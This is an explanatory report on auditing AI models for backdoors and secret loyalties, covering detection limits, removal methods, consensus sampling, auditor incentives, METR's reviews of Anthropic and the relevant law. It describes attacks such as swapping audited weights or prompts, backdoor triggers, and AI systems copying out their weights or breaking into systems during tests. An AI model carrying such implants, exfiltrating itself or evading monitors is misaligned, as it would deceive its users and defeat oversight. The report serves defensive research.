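The weak point is that the company usually computes the second hash. A dishonest company could send back the hash it recorded at the audit, or hash the approved weights on one machine and serve customers a different model from another. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore ideally have the hardware enforce the check, and they would repeat it periodically because someone could swap the model after it passed. They also warn that someone could swap the system prompt. A malicious prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger, making the approved weights misbehave for every customer. A hash of the weights would not reveal this, so the auditor should check the prompt too.

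### Plans A, B and C

Davidson set out three plans in a January 2026 research note for Forethought. They differ in how many of these protections a company has.

| | Plan C | Plan B | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents swaps of the deployed weights or prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way | No | No | Yes |
| What an attacker can still try | Putting an unaudited model into service | Training on data that nobody tracked | Getting poisoned data past both the filters and the audit |

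Suppose an audit catches 80% of implants in the weights it examines. Under Plan C, an attacker who can swap the model avoids the audit, so the detection rate against that attacker is zero. Under Plan B, it is 80%. If Plan A's data screening caught half of the implants the audit missed, the combined rate would be 90%. Moving from Plan C to Plan B makes the most difference and requires no progress in auditing. Davidson likewise calls Plan C purely an information security problem, and would give it about 5% of new machine-learning research effort, compared with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A.

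Davidson does not expect Plan B to be enough in the long run. He thinks it more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering much faster by then. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he considers Plan B more likely. Faster engineering can't fully make up for waiting, since a company cannot go back and log training it has already done. If its newest model learned from text written by an older, unlogged one, nobody can check the older model's training data, however complete the record of the new training is. Even under Plan A, Davidson would use text generated partway through a training run only after someone had traced and vetted its source.

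Davidson guessed that the frontier companies were at Plan C as of January 2026, but he did not discuss any company individually. Banerjee and Aarne similarly describe infrastructure security, data auditing and model auditing as all "significantly underdeveloped", and they doubt that market incentives alone will fix this. Part of the reason is that the controls slow down the researchers who work under them. A company that has moved beyond Plan C could demonstrate it fairly easily by letting an outsider compare the hash of an audited model with the hash of the one its customers use. Demonstrating Plan A would take much more work, because the outsider would also need to check the company's training records.

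## What can be done when an audit finds nothing?

A model that passes an audit may still have a backdoor or hidden loyalty that the auditor missed. Its developer can reduce the danger without finding it by retraining the model, accepting only answers that other models might also have given, keeping the weights to test later with better methods, or checking the model's work as it is produced. These measures would be worthwhile even with much better auditors, because mathematicians have shown that some backdoors would escape any practical audit.

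### Limits on detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can efficiently detect certain backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. For a restricted class of networks, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even an auditor with all the weights and unlimited computing power could do barely better than guess whether someone had tampered with the model.

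Neither result shows that any language model in use has such a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues studied networks whose random first layer never changes during training, unlike the first layer of an ordinary language model. They describe an earlier extension to language models as far from practical. The attackers in these proofs also control more of the training process than just the data.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. The backdoor works only if ordinary training teaches the model which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to install. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights.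 The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

To use Kaneko's result, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an audit that found nothing provides none. The result is therefore more useful after an incident, or once someone has found the poisoned examples in the training records.

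### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier question. Instead of deciding whether a model has a backdoor, the defender looks at one particular input and decides whether it is setting one off. They define this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
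2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f* that answers it differently from f. The two functions may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to tell which.

A defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose a normal function that already had an odd exception at that input, then "backdoor" it by moving the exception elsewhere. The defender could not then tell which function was the original.

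The defender can detect a backdoor trigger by training a new model to imitate the suspect function. They run the function on many random inputs, train the new model on the results, and then compare the two on the input in question. If their outputs differ, the defender flags the input.

Suppose the trigger appears in one input in a million and the defender collects 10,000 training samples. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is at most 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1%. So at least 99% of the time, the copy learns only from normal answers and cannot learn the backdoor.

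The copy also has to be accurate, which takes more samples when the possible functions are more varied. The usual measure of this variety is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. With m samples, the best general method gets a random input wrong with probability at most about the VC dimension divided by m, which is 1% for a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 samples. The defender would therefore miss the trigger at most about 2% of the time, either because the sample contained it or because the copy got it wrong. This bound again depends on the trigger being drawn at random, since an attacker who could choose it would pick an input that copies tend to get wrong.

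If the trigger covered one input in a hundred, the defence would fail. A sample of 100 inputs would contain the trigger 63% of the time, and 100 inputs are too few to guarantee that the copy is accurate. In general, the trigger has to be much rarer than one divided by the VC dimension. Training several copies on separate samples and taking a majority vote helps, because the defence can then work even if a few copies saw the trigger.

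### Why this does not carry over to language models

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a large language model the guarantee would require at least billions of samples and a trigger that appears less than once in that many inputs. Training a good copy might cost nearly as much as training the original. The method with the best guarantee takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably sized circuit can compute.

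Language models also write text, and two clean models will word the same answer differently, so a disagreement means little unless the defender can compare meanings. Even with yes-or-no answers, if a trigger appeared once in a million inputs, a copy that was wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs would raise 10,000 false alarms for each appearance of the trigger.

Real attackers can choose their triggers instead of drawing them at random. If they choose a password that never occurs in ordinary text, the training samples don't determine how a clean copy would respond to it. A secret loyalty that is always active isn't rare, so the copy would learn it along with everything else. If the copy started from the same base model as the suspect, it might even pick up a hidden trait from seemingly unrelated answers, through subliminal learning.

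Forethought suggests a looser version for language models. The defender would train a smaller model on data without the password, then test whether the gap between the two models' output probabilities widens when the password is present. This method would come with no guarantee, but a company could run it while the model was in use and have a trusted model examine the inputs with the widest gaps.

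Some defences avoid learning a copy. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and an exception that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long branch. Christiano and colleagues show that if the trees are limited in size and the inputs are uniformly random, a defender can flag any input that ends up unusually deep. This takes no longer than running the tree once. They hope for similar shortcuts that use how other models compute their answers, but nobody has one for language models, where the equivalent of a long branch is much harder to recognise.

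### Retraining after the attacker's last access

Retraining makes sense only once the attacker can no longer reach the model, the data or the training code, because otherwise they can put the implant back. After that, the attacker can't respond to the defender's changes. The sleeper-agent experiments showed that further training removes some backdoors and leaves others, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether it worked. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found similarly varied results in models that use tools, from complete erasure to full persistence.

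Practising on backdoors the developer knows about is one way to improve the odds. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion weights and up to eight backdoors each. Some backdoors switched the language of the model's output, while others changed its mood or use of capitals, or made the model write a fixed sentence. The team trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the other triggers.

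In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, training away the backdoor that switched its output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French and those that changed capitals. The same amount of training on only clean text left the backdoors working, so extra training by itself does not explain the suppression. But the fixed-sentence backdoors almost always survived the removal of other kinds, and an unknown backdoor may well survive too.

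*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a procedure. The defender adds a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it out, hoping that the unknown backdoor relies on some of the same internal mechanisms. In tests on models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, this made hidden backdoors substantially less successful at getting the models to comply with harmful requests. It worked for triggers as different as a random string and a Shakespearean writing style.

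The method assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wanted the model to do, but not what triggers it. After an audit that found nothing, the developer would have to guess the behaviour. It could repeat the procedure for each of the behaviours it fears most, such as writing insecure code or disabling monitors, but each round of training risks damaging the model, and any dummy backdoor the developer inserted and failed to remove would be a new problem.

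Forethought proposes testing the same idea on secret loyalties. The defender trains ten passwords into the model and then trains them out, hoping that this also removes an eleventh, unknown one. To get some evidence of whether this works, the defender could train out only five and test whether the other five still work. If the training removed only half of all such backdoors, those other five would all stop working about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Seeing all five removed would therefore be encouraging, provided that the attacker's backdoor resembled the defender's.

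Forethought also suggests leaving the unknown password in place and overriding it. The developer would train in several passwords for bad behaviour along with a master password that cancels them all, then include the master password in every prompt the deployed model receives. This too would work only if the master password also cancels a password the developer has never seen.

All these experiments used backdoors with triggers. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists testing existing removal methods on secret loyalties as future work. There is less reason to expect these methods to remove a loyalty that is always active, because it has no trigger for the model to learn to ignore.

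### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing your hands. You can't see the germs, but washing removes them if they are there and does no harm if they aren't.

Their starting point is an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers and keeps only the last two digits, so that 37 + 45 gives 82 and 60 + 50 gives 10. It answers 15% of questions wrongly, and one of these may be 37 + 45. Instead of asking that question, the user picks a random number, say 62, and asks three others:

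- 37 + 62 = 99
- 45 − 62 = 83, since −17 wraps round to 83
- 99 + 83 = 82, since 182 loses its first digit

The random number cancels out, leaving the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with about 100 different random numbers and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 99% of the time. The user never finds out which questions the program gets wrong. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 37 + 45 would gain almost nothing, because the user rarely or never asks the program that question.

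Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to some simple machine-learning models. If the true answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, a user can ask the suspect model about two random points on a line through the input they care about, then extrapolate to that input. Repeating this and taking the median protects against maliciously wrong answers at some points. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas learning the function would require more data for every extra variable. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

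This demanding standard requires the cleaned-up answers to be essentially the same as those of a "canonical" model, which does not depend on the suspect model and which the defender would be happy to use. What the attacker put in the suspect model then makes no difference, provided that the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest sample. The method must also use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a new one.

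These techniques only work when the true answers have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues cover linear and polynomial formulas and a class that includes small decision trees. Nobody knows how to recover a good answer to "Should the board give this executive more power?" from a model's answers to other random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues present their work as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually help real systems, which seems fair.

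In a talk summarised in OpenAI Forum's *On Trust* (2024), Goldwasser argued for altering inputs, retraining models and verifying each step of training instead of relying on audits afterwards. She acknowledged that the cryptographic tools are hard to scale to large models.

### Accepting only answers that several models might give

A developer with several models can require an answer to be plausible to more than one of them. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a way to do this without knowing which models are safe. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. The procedure picks a model at random, has it write an answer, and calculates how likely each of the k models was to write exactly that answer. It then accepts the answer with probability

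(average of the s lowest probabilities) ÷ (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects the answer, it starts again with another randomly chosen model. After R rejections it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

Suppose three models write a line of code, and one has a backdoor that makes it insert an attacker's web address 90% of the time. The other two would each write the same malicious line once in 10,000 times. Picking one of the three at random would produce the malicious line 30% of the time. With s set to 2, the procedure accepts the line about once in every 3,000 times a model proposes it, so it outputs the line in about 0.01% of rounds. Over ten rounds, the risk is at most 0.1%.

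Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of harmful answers, the procedure's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Nobody has to define the harmful answers in advance or recognise them. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the k models to get past the procedure, so it matters here too that different developers' models are independent.

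The drawback is that the method sometimes abstains, and how often depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. The table is for three models, assuming that two are safe and that each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer.

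| Rounds allowed (R) | Maximum risk per million prompts | Maximum abstention rate, overlap 0.2 | Maximum abstention rate, overlap 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 99.95% |
| 10 | 10 | 35% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | Almost 0% | 8% |

With good overlap, 50 rounds are enough for a usable system that is still very safe, but if overlap is poor, the user has to accept either a system that almost never answers or a much higher risk. Overlap between language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. If it fell by 5% with each word, about 0.6% of it would remain after 100 words (0.95¹⁰⁰). Consensus sampling is therefore much better suited to giving short, constrained answers, such as whether to approve a change to a company's code, than to writing the code.

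In a small test, three sources produced images from 30 prompts, and one source hid a credit card number in each of its images. Choosing a source at random would have output a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never output one, and it abstained 37% of the time with one round but never with four. However, a test with 30 prompts can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 12%. The two honest sources were also the same image model, so they overlapped perfectly, whereas models from two different companies would overlap less.

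The guarantee is also much weaker against subtle favouritism than against a blatant backdoor. Suppose two clean models would each approve a company's merger 10% of the time and a compromised one would approve it 90% of the time. When the procedure gives an answer, it approves the merger about 17% of the time, compared with 37% if a model were chosen at random. The compromised model has still raised the approval rate by two thirds. If clean models already give the answer an attacker wants fairly often, multiplying that rate by R gives no useful limit on how often the procedure can give it. The guarantee covers only one prompt at a time, so small effects can add up over many prompts.

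A later paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a version that can return one of the rejected answers instead of abstaining when the rounds run out. That would suit a service that has to reply, but a developer looking for implants may prefer the abstentions, because they mark prompts on which the models disagree.

*Defense via Consensus* (2026) tries to prevent subliminal learning by requiring several teacher models to agree on the text that trains a student. With one model, K2.6, the abstentions came in or just after an animal's name, where two reference models had no continuation in common. A trusted model could examine such places as possible evidence of a hidden preference.

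### Keeping the weights for better audits

When an audit finds nothing, the developer can keep the weights so that auditors can test the model again whenever someone invents a better method. Suppose each year's new methods have a 15% chance of exposing a loyalty that earlier ones missed. The chance of exposure would be about 56% after five years (1 − 0.85⁵) and 80% after ten.

That prospect may also deter people from installing a loyalty. Davidson told AXRP that a company considering one could not know what tests its own staff or customers might run, or whether someone would discover a new method five years later and apply it to stored weights. It would also have to worry about records of the training data. He thinks that for most of the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, such a company would conclude that it might get caught. Superintelligent systems might eventually find a way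 to avoid detection.

The prospect of later discovery works best as a deterrent on someone with a career and a reputation to lose, such as an employee or a chief executive. A foreign state has less to fear from exposure, and anyone who expects to seize power within two years won't care much about a test five years away. Late discovery can't undo what the model has already done, although the developer would then know to re-examine any later models that learned from it.

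Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It did this for other reasons, including being able to make past models available again. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. The archive could serve auditors just as well, though it would deter more if a copy were also kept in the kind of secure store that Davidson proposes.

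Storing a model's weights also carries risk. *On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. One response is to keep such weights offline and isolated, much as laboratories keep samples of smallpox. This seems a reasonable compromise for auditing, since an auditor can run tests on an isolated machine, though each test requires access to the weights and so brings back some of the risk.

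### Checking the work instead of the model

A developer can also use a model it still doubts and have a trusted model check its work, as in AI control research. The aim is to stop harmful actions before they take effect, which Forethought counts as a win for the defender even if nobody ever learns that the model has an implant. This works best when the trusted model can immediately recognise a bad action, such as switching off a safety monitor, and worst when the harm is advice that slightly favours one person.

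## Who has the access and the motive to run these audits?

A good auditor has access to the model, its training data and its records, knows how to test them, and wants to find any backdoor or hidden loyalty. Few candidates meet all these conditions. The company that trained the model has the most access, but if the model is suspected of secretly serving the company's chief executive, the company's auditors work for the person under suspicion. The best choice of auditor, like the best choice of trusted model, therefore depends on whom the audited model might be serving.

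### Four auditors and three suspects

| Auditor | Access and skill | If the suspect is a foreign state | If the suspect is a company executive | If the suspect is the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full access, high skill | Wants to find an implant, may not want to announce it | Works for the suspect | Depends on the suspect for contracts and licences |
| A rival developer | High skill, usually only a customer's access | Wants to find it, unless the same state got into both companies | Wants to find it, and gains by exaggerating | Under the same pressure as the developer |
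| A government body | Mixed skill, and whatever access the law or a contract provides | Wants to find it, and has secret intelligence to help | Wants to find it, unless the executive is an ally | Works for the suspect |
| An independent organisation | High skill but few staff, with access on the developer's terms | Wants to find it, but has no spies of its own | Wants to find it, but the suspect can end the audit | Wants to find it, but cannot compel anyone |

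A foreign state is the easiest suspect to pursue, because none of the four potential auditors has much reason to protect it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that most companies lack the expertise to defend against intelligence services, while US federal agencies have decades of experience with them. A developer's motive can change once a model is released. In a scenario Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a company learns nine months after release that its coding agent has been planting flaws in American software, and every system updated in those months might be compromised. The risk of such an outcome gives a developer a strong reason to search for backdoors before release, but also a reason to keep quiet about any it finds later.

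If the suspect is an executive, an internal audit is much more useful when the auditors report to someone the executive can't dismiss. Forethought recommends strong, independent boards for this oversight. A rival company would have more motive to find a hidden loyalty, but it would also benefit from a false accusation, so its findings need evidence that others can check. Rivals are also unlikely to get deep access. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information with competitors in private, and that people who have tried to set up such exchanges found it very difficult.

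An independent organisation could avoid some of this by running the rival's model itself. The audit would then benefit from a trusted model built on separate data and infrastructure, without the rival's staff reading the developer's secrets.

### When the tester is the suspect

Hidden loyalties to the government are the hardest to audit for. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a 2026 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, argues that the executive branch has a strong motive to look for loyalties to a foreign state or an AI company, but none to look for loyalty to its own leaders.

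Government offices in every branch use the same few commercial models to research, summarise and draft, so a slight bias could influence all of them at once. FAI says every institution now positioned to test these models is in the executive branch. Its examples are the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the National Security Agency and the agencies' own red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses.

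The companies also depend on the executive branch. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. The executive also controls export licences for chips, antitrust enforcement and the security approvals that products need before agencies may buy them. An official might not even have to ask for a loyalty. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest that companies will bias their models unprompted if they think this will speed up approval or help them win a contract. FAI warns that the access an evaluator needs to check a model's loyalties can be used to shape the model's behaviour.

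FAI's argument about motives is convincing, but FAI overstates the executive's monopoly. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Claude Mythos 5 and has no obvious reason to protect an American president, although its government might have diplomatic reasons not to publish the findings. METR, which is independent of government, now has staff inside Anthropic. FAI also calls the government's evaluations classified, but in 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. That evaluation fits FAI's prediction about motives, since CAISI was looking for a foreign principal.

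### Courts, Congress and inspectors

Courts can stop government pressure when someone can prove it, but FAI's example is discouraging. Officials in the Biden administration pressed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation, and two lower courts concluded that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding that question. It held that the people suing lacked standing because they had not shown that the government's actions caused them a particular injury that a court could remedy. Someone harmed by a secret loyalty would find this harder to prove, since they might never learn that the model's answer was biased, let alone trace the bias to an official.

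Congress can demand documents, call witnesses and withhold funding without waiting for an injured citizen to sue. FAI wants it to create an evaluator within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or in a new body similarly protected from the president. Dillingham and colleagues suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it closed in 1995. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models used in government and their commercial versions.

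The GAO is a sensible place for such a team, because its head serves a 15-year term and the president cannot simply dismiss them. But the team would have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. Congress may also lose interest when the president's party controls both chambers. Forethought therefore suggests giving information about AI projects to legislators from all the major parties, so that the opposition would at least know what to ask.

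The new evaluator would also need a standard to judge models against. FAI wants models to be loyal to the law and the Constitution above any official, but people disagree about what those require, and a congressional committee could push for its own interpretation. The evaluator would need less agreement for a name-swap test, which could give a model the same request from the current president and from several predecessors and measure whether it helps one of them more.

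Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse within federal agencies, could examine how an agency chose and tested a model. They have staff, access to agency records and some legal independence. But they work inside the executive branch, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An inspector general can probably catch an official who interferes with a purchase, but offers little protection against a president who does the same.

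### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the US government argued in court that a developer's influence over its own model was a security risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

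*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the litigation. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its models. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

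The government's concern is reasonable in general, since a developer can tamper with its own model before or after an audit. But it applies to every developer, including the companies the Pentagon would use instead of Anthropic. The possibility of tampering is also not evidence that Claude has an implant. The restrictions Anthropic wanted were unlike a hidden loyalty, because Anthropic demanded them openly.

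A buyer can reduce this risk without excluding the supplier. The Pentagon could keep the audited weights on its own machines and check their hashes, which would leave only the implants the audit missed.

The dispute also supports FAI's argument about leverage, because other developers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms. But it also shows that courts are more useful against open pressure than *Murthy* alone would suggest, since Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could sue. If a company quietly gave in and built a hidden loyalty into its model, neither it nor the government would have any reason to go to court.

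### What auditors want to see

Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought ask developers to give auditors comprehensive access to a model's internals and training data. Ideally, auditors would also see:

- the code for the training algorithms
- the code that generated the training data
- the history of changes to that code, showing who made each one
- logs of other relevant information

They reason that installing a secret loyalty may take very specific techniques, which are much easier to spot in the code and data than in the finished model. They would also give auditors the developer's best AI systems for AI research. Otherwise, a few executives could use those systems to create a loyalty that nobody else has the tools to find.

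If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought proposes as a fallback that an internal team run the deeper audits while outsiders run more limited ones. This should work fairly well against a foreign state, but it is a poor arrangement when the suspect is an executive, because the suspect's own employees would run the deeper audits.

One good reason for developers to limit auditors' access is security, since everyone with access to a model is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

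Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive, and that some could help malicious actors. Resources are also a constraint, because security controls take up researchers' time and, as Banerjee and Aarne note, a comprehensive audit of a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes a lot of computing power.

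The risk of theft is a good reason not to send an auditor a copy of the weights, but the auditor can still examine them on an isolated machine at the company. Trade secrets are a good reason to keep details out of a published report, but a weaker reason to keep them from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Cost is a harder problem to solve, especially for smaller developers. An executive with something to hide could also give any of these reasons, so Forethought wants independent auditors to have enough access to check whether a company's redactions are appropriate.

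### What METR could establish at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which includes secret loyalties, is low. The report spends less than a page on this claim and far more on unintended misalignment, including the context-dependent kind that appears only in some situations. Anthropic acknowledges that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this is no substitute for an audit by another company.

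Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October, based only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

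An outsider with only a document can therefore test its argument and notice evidence that the public has not seen. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the strength of its case on this basis, but could not establish whether the models had an implant because the reviewers did not examine the models, the training data or the code. If someone had kept a fact out of the internal report, the reviewers would have had little chance of discovering it. Anthropic could also have redacted the review or blocked its publication, though it did neither.

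METR had much more access for another assessment, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It had a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

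More access led to more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

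Preparing material for an outside evaluator can also uncover problems before the evaluator has reviewed anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests, and had found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while putting together material for METR, staff found transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

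### How independent is the evaluator?

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Employee-like access may fall well short of Forethought's list, since most employees of a company with good security can't copy the weights or read all the training data.

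Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that if METR were held to the rules for accountants, it might have to withdraw, since accountants would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

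Gyges is right about authority, which matters most when the suspect is an executive, because an executive might be able to end the arrangement. But his conclusion is too harsh if a "check" includes making problems public. METR has repeatedly disagreed with Anthropic in print. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. An evaluator like METR can't stop a company from releasing a model, but it makes a false assurance harder to maintain. If Anthropic removed the team, other people would notice and ask why.

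The evaluators with the best access have so far used it mostly to study accidental misalignment and the pace of AI research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that also involved Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. None of METR's published reviews was mainly a search for secret loyalties.

### What the law requires

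The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest formal powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including adversarially, and protect them against tampering. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers who do not comply. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it offers little protection where a secret loyalty planted by a government might be most dangerous.

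A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. Neither the Act nor the code specifically requires a search for secret loyalties, but a developer could include one when assessing the risk of losing control of a model.

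California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as large numbers of deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that quietly favoured one politician would probably not meet that definition, and a model loyal to the chief executive might not count as having escaped its developer's control.

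CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The companies can decide not to continue, and CAISI has no general power to demand a model's training data. More recently, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but this pledge is not a legal duty either.

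A federal law could fill these gaps or widen them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked Anthropic draft bill, a variation on the proposed Frontier Act, to be stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. He did not find it clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### Government red teams

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund regular attempts to compromise AI companies. They base this proposal on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command.

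In their version, intelligence agencies would try to break into a company's data stores, computing clusters and development systems. Private security firms would start with some access and try to sabotage or subvert a model on isolated test equipment. The firms would begin with every advantage, including full knowledge of the defences, and lose some in each round, which would show how much protection a company needs. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, participation could be compulsory for leading developers with large federal contracts.

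The main advantage is that auditors would face implants made by a skilled opponent in a realistic development process, and their findings could be checked against known answers. The results would still be rough. If auditors found eight of ten implants, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Banerjee and Aarne also say they don't know how to run such an exercise for poisoned web text, whose effects have to survive all the later training.

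The exercises would help most against foreign states. If the suspect is the government, they could increase the risk, because intelligence agencies would learn how to get into the systems where companies train their models. The results would be classified, and other companies would receive only anonymised lessons. Observers from Congress and an independent evaluator would reduce the risk from the government, as would excluding its teams from the part where people practise subverting models.

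### Tools the developer does not control

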